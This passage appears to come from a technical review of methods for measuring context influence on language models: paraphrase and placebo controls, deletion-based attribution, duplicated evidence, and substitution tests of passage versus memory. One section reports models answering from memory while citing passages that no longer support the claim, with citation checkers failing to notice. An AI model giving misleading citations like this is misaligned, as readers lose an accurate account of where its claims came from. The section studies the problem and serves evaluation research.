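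Lorup's explanation is that the words of the public statement stay the same, but their activations change because the model computes them while attending to the private reasoning. The activations therefore carry traces of that reasoning, which the verifier may read. A larger run made 13,734 length-matched comparisons across three checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). With a threshold of 0.05 nats per token, the proposer's private reasoning influenced the verifier in 23.6 to 39.3% of comparisons. The rate in the other direction was 2.3 to 7.0%, although most of those comparisons used a continuation that the experimenter had prompted.

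To check the explanation, Lorup cut the path from the private tokens to the public ones and scored everything again. The original and the donor then gave bit-identical scores in all 13,734 comparisons. Lorup notes that this is partly true by construction, since a block with no path to the scored text cannot affect it. But it confirms that no other path remained and that the scores don't change on their own.

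The experiment cannot isolate which feature of the original block mattered, because a donor from another sample differs in topic, vocabulary and numbers as well as in reasoning. Including a paraphrase of the original block among the donors would have shown how much of the shift came from wording alone.

### How much does wording matter?

Estimates of how much a prompt's wording matters vary widely. The review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested frontier models on 1,037 questions from a law school entrance exam using three prompts, one with no extra instructions, one with an expert persona, and one with a constrained answer format. Across the three, GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0%.

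Progress explains part of the difference, and the measuring method explains another part. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates each. It first scored the answer options by log-likelihood, a form of fixed-text scoring. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Under some templates a model gives the right option in other words, so the scored wording loses probability although the answer hasn't changed. A test for influence that uses fixed-text scoring is therefore likely to pick up changes of format as well.

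We also can't infer much from stable accuracy about questions without a right answer. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 45 models about choices such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Adding "right?" to a statement such as "Luna is the better choice" changed the rate of agreement by between −32 and +32 points, depending on the model, and newer models tended to resist. Adding "maybe?" instead raised agreement in all 45, by an average of 19.6 points. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of invented creatures, Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of one request. But *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 dilemmas about what to protect with paraphrases approved by two judge models, and found no reliable shift in the choices of four models.

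*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives one possible reason for the sensitivity. In small open models, the activations for prompts with the same meaning moved apart through the layers instead of converging. Forcing them to coincide at a chosen layer made the outputs less sensitive. The template usually affected next-token scores more than the question did.

No general figure for "normal" sensitivity to rewording can therefore serve as a baseline. The experimenter has to measure that sensitivity on the same model, questions and scale as the effect under study. *POSIX* (2024) shows that fixed-text scoring can also measure it, by taking a response to one wording of a prompt and scoring it again under other wordings with the same intent.

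### Paraphrases as a control

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this by swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was clinically irrelevant, and separately by rewording one sentence while leaving the gender alone. A small version of DeepSeek R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording, a difference well within chance. Without the second figure, the first could look like evidence of bias. In a larger version of the model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

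The amount of rewording has to match the edit under study, because heavier rewording can flip more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, rewording 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of answers, and rewording 60% flipped 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a model paraphrase each text until the share of changed tokens matched that of the edit. This worked for small edits, but when an edit changed more than a fifth of the text, fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases came close enough, and the rest changed too little.

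They then revisited a study that had concluded that gender and writing style influence medical models. Only five of 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller of two models. Running the same prompt repeatedly would have been too weak a control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not account for the whole difference.

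Their most relevant result for unchanged answers comes from 4,472 short biographies, where models had to say whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a nat. This almost never changed the answer, because the log-odds were typically far from zero. For Qwen3-32B, gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. The shift was still clear because Yang and colleagues tracked its sign. Paraphrases raise the log-odds in some biographies and lower them in others, so their effects tend to cancel, whereas gender shifted them in a consistent direction. A suggestion should be easier to detect for the same reason, since it names the answer it is expected to favour.

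Paraphrases can also serve as a control for whole documents. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model scientific papers and questions about them. It answered 49.0% of the questions correctly from the original papers and 48.7% from paraphrases. When they altered one fact so that a different answer became correct, accuracy fell to 44.5%. Rewording alone had almost no effect, so the altered fact must explain nearly all of the drop. They also inserted irrelevant text of matched length to separate the effect of the evidence from that of a longer input.

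### Why the placebo should repeat the answer

Irrelevant text of the same length can serve as a control for the real context. But a control for "I think it's B" has to include the letter B, because *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models raise the score of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The paper called this effect contextual entrainment.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, showed that whole sentences also become more probable when they have already appeared in the prompt. They put "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured the probability of the Paris sentence as an answer. Across many such pairs and six models, appearing in the prompt raised a sentence's log-probability by about two nats per token, which is more than a sevenfold rise in the probability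 of each token. False sentences also became more probable. If a remark about the weather serves as the placebo for "I think it's B", some of the measured difference may therefore come from the letter B appearing in the prompt rather than from the user's opinion.

A good placebo also matches the context in other respects. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which studied false medical evidence, used sentences of about the same length chosen at random from real clinical trials. Du and colleagues compared statements about the subject of a question with similar statements about other subjects. The relevant statements had significantly higher persuasion scores for at least 95% of open question types and at least 83% of yes-or-no types, depending on the model.

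### A worked comparison

For the running example, the controls fit together as follows.

1. Before looking at any results, choose the text to score and the scale. Here they are the letter B and its log-odds.
2. Score B with the suggestion and without it.
3. Reword the suggestion several times, keeping its meaning and its confidence, and score B after each version. "I believe it's B" will do, but "It's B, right?" won't, given what a single tag did in Parikh's experiment.
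4. Write equally many placebos with the same number of tokens, in the same place, which mention B without favouring it, such as "I just looked at B". Score B after each.
5. Compare the suggestions with the placebos.

Suppose the scores come out like this, with made-up numbers:

| Text added to the question | Probability of B | Log-odds of B | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's B" and five rewordings | 98.6, 98.8, 98.9, 99.0, 99.1, 99.3% | 4.25 to 4.95 | 4.57 |
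| Six placebos | 95.5, 96.1, 96.3, 96.5, 97.0, 97.4% | 3.06 to 3.62 | 3.32 |
| Nothing | 96.0% | 3.18 | 3.18 |

Removing the original suggestion shifts the log-odds by 1.42 nats. Of this, 0.14 is the average effect of adding a few words that include B, as measured by the placebos. Another 0.03 arises because the original wording is slightly more effective than the average rewording. The remaining 1.25 nats are the difference between the average rewording and the average placebo, and are the best estimate of what the content contributed.

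Every suggestion scores above every placebo. If the two kinds of text had the same effect, the twelve scores would separate this way by chance once in 924 times. The comparison takes thirteen passes through the network.

The same shift of 1.42 nats would not have shown that the suggestion influenced the model if the placebos had ranged from 94% to 99.2% (2.75 to 4.82 in log-odds). The original suggestion, at 4.60, would have fallen inside that range, and some remarks that favoured no answer would have raised the probability of B just as much.

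With many questions, a few rewordings of each are enough. For each question *i*, Yang and colleagues compute

*D*ᵢ = *d*(original, edited) − *d*(original, reworded)

where *d* is a distance between answer distributions, such as the KL divergence, and then test whether the average *D* is above zero. To study a suggestion, one can use signed changes in log-odds instead of distances, which keeps the direction. The average then shows whether suggestions affect this model in general, while the table above concerns a single question.

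### What a shift above the spread establishes

If the suggestion shifts the model's probabilities clearly more than rewordings and placebos do, this shows that its content caused a change in the output distribution, even though the suggestion agreed with the model's answer. This finding holds for the text scored and the alternatives used, and a different placebo might change the measured size of the effect.

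The 1.25-nat increase in log-odds doesn't show that the model needed the suggestion, since it is compatible with the earlier estimate that only 3 or 4% of the model's B answers depended on it. It also doesn't show that the model reasoned from the suggestion. The same increase could come from a general tendency to agree with users, or from a remark that made the model notice a relevant detail in option B.

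A shift within the spread is even weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues caution that paraphrases may slightly change the meaning, especially in medical texts, which widens the spread and makes real effects harder to detect. Their data sets were also small. For a single question, one can conclude at most that the suggestion moved the probabilities no more than ordinary rewording does, which may be all a user needs to know.

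The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. An outsider can estimate the log-odds from sampled answers, but that again takes hundreds of runs for each version of the prompt. Even the exact log-odds can stay almost unchanged after removing context that mattered, for example if a retrieved passage elsewhere in the prompt also points to B.

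## What happens to deletion tests when the same evidence appears more than once?

Long prompts often contain the same fact in several places. A search tool may return five news stories based on one agency report, and a company's annual report may give its net income in a table and again in the summary. If a model uses that annual report to answer a question about net income, deleting the table leaves the figure in the summary, so the answer stays the same. Running the test more times or measuring exact token probabilities doesn't help much, because the probability of the answer barely changes.

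### Scoring sources by deletion

Context attribution is the task of tracing a response back to the parts of the context that produced it. Researchers divide the context into sources, such as sentences or paragraphs, and give each source a score. The simplest score, called leave-one-out, is fixed-text scoring repeated once per source. The experimenter keeps the model's original response *R*, deletes source *s*ᵢ from the context *C*, and measures how much less likely *R* becomes given the question *Q*:

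LOOᵢ = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *s*ᵢ)

Testing a context with *d* sources requires *d* + 1 passes through the network, which takes a lot of compute for a long document. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, developed shortcuts that can approximate these scores 300 or more times faster.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sources at once. In each run, every source has an even chance of staying (*v*ᵢ = 1) or going (*v*ᵢ = 0), and they record the log-odds of the original response. They then fit a linear model that predicts these log-odds from the sources present:

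log-odds of *R* ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d *v*_d

The fit uses LASSO, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|*w*ᵢ|, that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

The penalty helps when few sources matter. In one example, a context about Antarctica had 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to identify the two that mainly produced the response. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows as *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sources that matter and *d* is the total number of sources.

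A linear model assumes that the effects of sources add up. They did in the Antarctica example, where deleting both sentences had about the same effect as the two separate deletions combined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the assumption fails when many sources contain the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are deleted.

### Two sources that each suffice

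Let *v* be 1 if the model gives the correct net income and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose *v* is 1 when the prompt contains the table, the summary or both, and 0 when it contains neither.

Deleting either the table or the summary alone changes *v* by 1 − 1 = 0, so leave-one-out gives both sources a score of zero. Deleting both changes *v* by 1 − 0 = 1, because the answer depended on having at least one of them.

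The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides this joint effect between the sources. Imagine adding the sources to an empty prompt one at a time. A source's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over all sets of sources that leave out *i*. If the table comes first, it adds 1, and if it comes second, it adds nothing, so its value is one half. The summary also gets one half.

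With real models, deletion scores vary by degree. If a model is right 96% of the time with both sources, 95% with either one and 10% with neither, leave-one-out gives each source a score of one percentage point. The Shapley value gives each source 43 points, and joint deletion gives the pair 86.

ContextCite's linear model also splits the credit equally, but with three or more copies the shares add up to less than the full effect. With unlimited random deletions and no penalty, a source's weight is the average outcome with the source minus the average outcome without it. If any one copy is enough and the full effect is 1, each of two copies gets a weight of 1 − ½ = ½, the same as its Shapley value. The table extends this example to more copies.

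| Copies | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Linear model, each | Linear model, total | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 1 |

If the same evidence appears five times and each random deletion removes each copy independently with probability 1/2, a copy affects the answer only when the other four are gone, which happens in one deletion out of 16 on average. One deletion out of 32 removes all five. An experimenter who runs 32 random deletions therefore has a 36% chance of never seeing the answer change, in which case they would give every copy a score of zero.

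### When the model also knows the answer

Now suppose the company is so well known that the model learned its net income in training. Parametric memory is then a third sufficient source, so *v* is 1 whatever the experimenter deletes from the prompt. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value, the linear model and joint deletion all give the table and the summary zero.

If the model's memory could be deleted too, removing all three sources would show that the answer depends on them, and each would have a Shapley value of one third. But editing the prompt can't remove what the model has memorized. If deleting the other two sources together has no effect on the answer, memory would have been enough to produce it, but the model may still have used the figure in the table.

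Researchers disagree about whether this zero is a mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept it because their method looks for what caused the response, and a model may not rely on the context for a fact already stored in its parameters. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, count it as a failure because the low score makes a supporting passage look irrelevant. They compared rankings of the sources before and after extra training that put some of the same knowledge into the model's parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the overlap for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four attribution methods.

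Both positions seem stronger than deletion tests can support. If the model already knows the fact, deleting the passage has zero measured effect whether the model used it or ignored it.

### Repeated facts in long documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often a document repeats the evidence for an answer. They took questions about long PDFs from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that marks where the evidence for each answer is. Claude searched each document for other places that state the same fact on their own. In the main test sample, 19.5% of 154 questions had at least one such copy. Two people who checked a subset found copies that Claude had missed, which suggests a true rate of about 30%. Repetition was most common in financial reports, where 9 of 17 questions had a copy.

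They then ran a deletion experiment on 157 facts, of which 59 had known copies and 98 seemed to appear only once. Each input in the main comparison had six pages, including a copy of the fact if it had one. The researchers hid text with grey boxes and asked the question again, first with only the marked location hidden and then with every known instance hidden. Three models read images of the pages, and a fourth read the text.

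Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, correctly answered 29 questions whose facts had copies. With the marked location hidden, 25 of the answers were still correct, but with the copies hidden too, only 9 were. Testing the marked location alone would have missed the model's dependence on the fact in 16 of the 29 cases, or 55%. Across the four models, it would have missed 41 to 56%. The range was 40 to 55% on inputs from the main test sample alone, where each model had only 10 to 14 correct answers and the uncertainty for one model ran from 10 to 78%. Hiding random text covering the same area changed at most about 10% of answers.

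These shares apply to prompts that contain a copy, as every prompt in the experiment did by design. Some of the remaining answers survived because the fact was not fully hidden. Excluding questions it could answer without the document, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 19 questions after the researchers hid what they thought was the only instance of the fact. In 14 of these, the fact was still readable or could be worked out from the rest of the input. In the other five, the model seems to have recalled the published document, so its memory served as the extra copy.

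The researchers also ran ContextCite on the text versions of these documents. When a fact appeared once, the best-ranked block containing the marked evidence had an average rank of 2.7. When the fact had copies, that block ranked 13th and received about a third of the usual score. All the instances together scored about as much as a single one normally does. This is close to the prediction in the table above for two or three copies, although the rankings varied considerably with the number of deletions.

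Misreading these results can lead a system to reject correct answers. A system called EVICT hides the region a model cites and withholds the answer if it doesn't change, assuming that the model wasn't using the document. If the model cited the marked location every time, this rule would reject 86% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers when the fact had a copy, compared with 16% when it didn't.

Benchmarks can also hide the problem by leaving out repeated evidence. To build DocAttriBench, its creators hid each element of a page in turn and marked as evidence the one whose absence made the right answer least likely. They then filtered out ambiguous cases, including information repeated on the page. Among the questions that Yuan and colleagues could match, the benchmark kept 68% of those without copies and only 37% of those with them, so the share with copies fell from 21% to 12%. Yuan and colleagues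 didn't have the filtering records, so they can't be sure that the filter caused the gap. If it did, single-deletion methods will look more reliable on this benchmark than on ordinary documents. Hint experiments are selective in a similar way, because they include only the cases where the answer changed.

### Crediting only what the rest of the context lacks

Some researchers think that duplicates should get little or no credit. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE, which credits a source only for what the remaining context cannot supply. It uses conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another once we know everything else:

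Δᵢ = *I*(*C*ᵢ; *T* | *C*₋ᵢ)

where *T* is the model's output, *C*ᵢ is the source, and *C*₋ᵢ is the rest of the context. This equals the average KL divergence between the output distribution given the whole context and the distribution given only *C*₋ᵢ. Dividing each Δᵢ by the sum of all of them gives the final scores.

Sengupta and colleagues give the example of someone asking for directions to a café. Person A says to turn left after two blocks, B repeats the advice, and C says something different. They argue that A should get the credit for the left turn and B almost none, because repetition can otherwise be mistaken for agreement among several independent sources.

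However, the paper proves that the formula gives exact duplicates zero each, since A's advice is as recoverable from B as B's is from A. Crediting only A would require another rule, such as favouring whoever spoke first. If the two duplicates are the only sources that matter, every Δᵢ is zero and the final scores have no meaningful denominator.

In one experiment, Sengupta and colleagues added overlapping passages to 30 prompts for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and scored sources only when the model's output stayed the same. Attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each token, spread credit across the overlapping passages, with a splitting score of 0.84. RISE and leave-one-out both scored 0.01. The two methods also tied on a second test, which checked whether deleting highly ranked sources hurt the answer more than deleting low-ranked ones. Their averages and standard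 deviations were identical to every reported digit. The experiment shows an advantage for RISE over attention weights but not over leave-one-out.

Results on exact repetition are harder to interpret because the paper reports different splitting scores for RISE. One table gives 0.50, worse than the 0.29 for attention, while another gives between 0.06 and 0.10. The text describes RISE as having the stronger suppression throughout and doesn't explain the difference.

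RISE can also score a group of sources as one unit. For the annual report, scoring the table and the summary together measures what the pair adds to everything else, which recovers the dependence that the separate scores miss. Someone still has to decide which sources belong in the group.

### What should duplicates score?

When each of two sources is enough on its own to produce the answer, these methods variously give them no credit, half the credit each, or full credit each. Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the score is for.

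A score of zero correctly shows that a particular passage can be deleted on its own. But it is unsafe to shorten a prompt by deleting every passage that scores zero. The table and the summary each score zero, so this would remove both and lose the fact.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favors sharing credit between duplicates. It considers a team of AI agents in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out gives every agent zero, because its clone can fill in, and the paper argues that a reasonable division should treat clones alike. Sharing makes sense when there is a fixed total to divide, such as a fee for the publishers whose articles supported an answer, but a publisher can get a larger share by submitting copies. If two publishers each supply one article that is enough for the answer, the Shapley value gives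 each of them half. If one of them submits its article twice, that publisher gets two thirds.

Full credit suits citation checking because the summary is a valid source for the company's net income even if the table gives the same number. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies such a rule to models that receive two inputs. The rule identifies every input that would have led to the same answer by itself, and if both would have, the result is that either sufficed. Trinh and colleagues similarly say that a supporting passage should keep its score after the model has learned the fact. However, a passage the model never used can also get full credit.

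None of these rules can identify which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions state the same fact, hiding either or both cannot show how the model used them. For example, if a table and a summary both give a number, a model that read only the table could produce the same result under every deletion as a model that combined the two. For detecting influence, reporting the effect of deleting the whole group is safer than interpreting how a method divided credit among the copies.

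### The cost of deleting groups

Testing every group of sentences is possible only for very short contexts. Leave-one-out takes 99 passes on a context of 98 sentences, but that context has 4,753 pairs and about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets. Researchers have to sample the groups, approximate their effects, or find likely duplicates first.

Shapley values usually require sampling. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses them to shorten prompts, found leave-one-out reasonable on a small computing budget but less accurate and less robust. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour search instead of random sampling, which lets it compute values for individual tokens. Even a Shapley-based ranking can pick a source that others duplicate. When Trinh and colleagues tested TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, its top-ranked source alone recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but deleting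 that source lost only 6% of the gain.

AttriBoT saves work by reusing computations, using a smaller model in place of the large one, and scoring whole paragraphs first. It discards the paragraphs with low scores and scores individual sentences only in the rest. This assumes that a paragraph's score is roughly the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

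If two sentences in the same paragraph state the net income, deleting either one leaves the other, so each scores near zero although the paragraph scores high. An experimenter can notice that mismatch. But if the net income appears in a table in one paragraph and a summary in another, both paragraphs score near zero, and AttriBoT may discard them before scoring any of their sentences.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all leave-one-out scores to within an error ε using on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε model calls, regardless of the prompt's length. They prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. The guarantee requires that the model respond smoothly as tokens gradually fade out of its attention, and their tests on a small Llama model were consistent with this. But an accurate estimate of leave-one-out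 still gives both duplicates a score of zero. The method also works for fixed groups of tokens, so it could test duplicates together if someone had already grouped them.

Yuan and colleagues tried to automate that grouping. Their program writes down the fact that a region supplies, searches the document for similar passages, and asks a model whether each one states the same fact by itself. It then hides every match along with the original region. For Qwen2.5-VL, this cut the share of surviving answers from 86% to 38%. Hiding every text block that contained a known copy cut it to 24%. Hiding the same amount of unrelated text had almost no effect, so the shorter input alone does not explain the drop.

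The program missed many copies. Over whole documents, it found about half the pages that contained one, and a single missed copy can be enough for the model to still answer correctly. Hiding every block that shared a number or key phrase with the original was more thorough, leaving only 21% of answers correct. But this rule hid three times as much text, and most of the extra blocks were not copies. On questions whose facts had no known copy, it changed whether the answer was correct in 9.5% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the more careful search. Deleting too few blocks can therefore hide real dependence on a fact, while deleting too many can make an answer seem to depend on that fact when the model needed something else in the deleted text.

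## Did the answer come from the passage or from memory?

Deleting a passage usually doesn't change an answer that the model has also memorized. In a substitution test, the experimenter makes the passage conflict with the model's memory by replacing a value in the passage with a false one, then asks the question again. If the experimenter changes every "2007" in the passage to "1985", an answer of 1985 came from the passage and an answer of 2007 came from memory. Longpre and colleagues introduced this method for question answering in 2021 and called it entity substitution.

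*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applies it to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool fetches passages and the model answers from them with citations. A citation suggests both that the passage supports the claim and that the model took the claim from the passage. If the model answered from memory and then cited a passage that happens to agree, the reader is misled about where the claim came from.

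### Changing a date in every passage

Abbas and colleagues used 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages. Skip the case if the value is also in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask again. If the model reports the false value, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, the claim counts as coming from memory.
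4. Discard the case if the answer contains neither value, or if it contains both and the choice between them is unclear.

When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But when they put the start of the Seljuk Empire in 1866, the model kept the correct date of 1037 and cited two passages that now contradicted it.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
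|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are less certain. Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four larger models cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for other claims, so a citation is almost no help in telling whether a claim came from the passage or from memory.

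An earlier version of the experiment gave higher rates because it edited the passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in the text, and a model that read the year off the heading would seem to have remembered it. Hand labelling of a sample of answers revealed the problem, disagreeing with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles and excluding values that appeared in the question cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Any remaining copy of the original value can invalidate a substitution test, much as a remaining duplicate invalidates a deletion test.

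### Can a citation checker catch it?

The usual way to check a citation is to ask a second model whether the claim follows from the passage. Abbas and colleagues used this check to try to distinguish claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passage, and did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it wrote, so the passage does support the claim.

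With unedited passages, even a perfect checker would fail, because the passage and the model's memory contain the same value. That can't explain this result, because the checker read edited passages. None of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 memory claims contained the value it reported, but for 96.5% of passage claims, the cited passage did. Searching the cited passage for the year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the entailment model gave the memory claims a higher average score than the passage claims, 0.33 against 0.21. So the experiment mainly shows that these checkers overlook a changed date.

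### Ten ways to detect a memory claim

Editing the passages and asking again requires the model to generate a full new answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether ten methods that need less computation could predict the result. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

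| What the method measures | Methods | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|---|
| How much the passages change the probabilities at the disputed value | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change, averaged over the sentence | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| How much individual passages contribute to the claim | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether the passages entail the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood margins between memory and passages | 1 | 0.46 |

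The best methods keep the text fixed and compare the model's predictions at a single position, the disputed year, with and without the passages. If the passages barely change the predictions, the claim is more likely to come from memory. Averaging over the sentence weakens this signal because only one token in about a dozen carries the year.

Leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time, averaged about 0.61. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite, which fits a linear model to many random deletions, on only one language model, where it scored 0.51. They suggest that deletion works poorly because it removes support without forcing the model to choose between two values.

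Even the best signal was too weak to use for flagging suspicious citations. Memory claims are so rare that, on every model and at every flagging rate, fewer than half of the flagged claims actually came from memory. The figure of 0.79 also depends on the detector knowing which value to examine. When it had to search the whole answer for suspicious numbers, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

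### What the model knew and what it used

The more serious problem is that the signal measures whether the model already knew the answer. Probabilities read with the passages in place predicted almost nothing, because a supporting passage makes the model confident in the year whether or not it already knew it. All the useful information was in the predictions without the passages and in how much the passages changed them.

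The model is more likely to answer from memory if it can produce the original value without any passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 claims and answered 13.2% of them from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims where it couldn't. The signal works because of this difference, but the AUROC fell to 0.65 among those 220 claims, where someone would most want to know the answer's source.

The two splits can be combined into four groups:

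| Without passages | With edited passages | Claims | What this suggests about the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the original value | Gives the false value | 191 | Either source could have produced it |
| Gives the original value | Keeps the original value | 29 | Memory was enough, even against the passages |
| Does not give it | Gives the false value | 199 | The model needed the passages |
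| Does not give it | Keeps the original value | 6 | Unclear |

The substitution test attributes both the 191 and the 199 claims to the passages. This is well supported for the 199. For the 191 (45% of the total), either the passage or memory alone would have been enough to produce the original answer. The test shows that the model follows the passage when it conflicts with memory, but it can't show that memory contributed nothing when the two agreed.

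In the six odd cases, the model couldn't give the value from the question alone, but it did give the value when shown edited passages that no longer stated it. Other details in the passages may have helped it recall the value. If so, the value came from memory, but the answer still depended on the context.

### Does behaviour under conflict carry over to agreement?

A substitution test uses a model's answer to an edited prompt to infer the source of its answer to the original prompt. The passage agrees with the model's memory in the original prompt but conflicts with it in the edited one. The inference works only if the model treats the passage the same way in both.

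In tests by Abbas and colleagues, larger edits led to more claims being attributed to memory. When they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 18 to 40 years, or 120 to 200 years, the share for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.6%, 8.2% and 16.3% respectively. The original answers existed before anyone chose a false date, so their sources can't depend on that choice. At least part of the difference must come from the model rejecting implausible dates. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their measure is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence" than as provenance in general.

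Small edits are closer to agreement, so 4.6% is probably a better guide to how often this model overrides its passages. A model can also use an agreeing passage and reject a conflicting one. Someone who checks a date in an encyclopedia may rely on it if the date looks right and distrust it if it dates the iPhone to 1967. A researcher using a substitution test would conclude that this person had answered from memory in both cases.

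In a quarter of the cases for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest Qwen model tested, the answer reported the false value, gave the true one as well, and said that the source looked wrong. This happened once with the 7B model and never with the smaller ones. Such answers draw on both the passage and memory, so neither label fits them. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages because they state the false value, but three people who labelled 120 of the model's answers tended to assign them to memory. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

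### Small changes to the prompt can reverse the result

Earlier experiments disagreed widely about whether models answer from the passage or from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. Models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the passage about 96% of the time in a later study by Xie and colleagues. The proposed explanation is that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage describing the original person or place, so models can detect the edit. Xie and colleagues instead used fluent passages written around the false answer. Jeripity Venkata did not test this directly, but it fits the finding that models are less likely to accept larger changes to dates.

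Jeripity Venkata did test the effect of the prompt, using 450 factual questions and five recent models. Each document was one sentence asserting a false answer. When the document came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time. When the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second design, four of the five models held on to well-known facts clearly more often than obscure ones.

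Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false document every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Each model's knowledge and the document were the same in both conditions. A substitution result therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and an experimenter who changes the instructions between the original run and the edited one could easily misidentify the source of the answer.

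Claude and GPT-5.5 also almost always followed a single false sentence, and did so almost as often for famous facts as for obscure ones. A substitution test would therefore attribute nearly every answer to the document, including answers the models could reliably give without it.

### Comparing agreement with conflict directly

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that either agreed or conflicted with their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contained an implausible contradiction than when it agreed, even though the prompt said to answer only from the passage. When the prompt instead said to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

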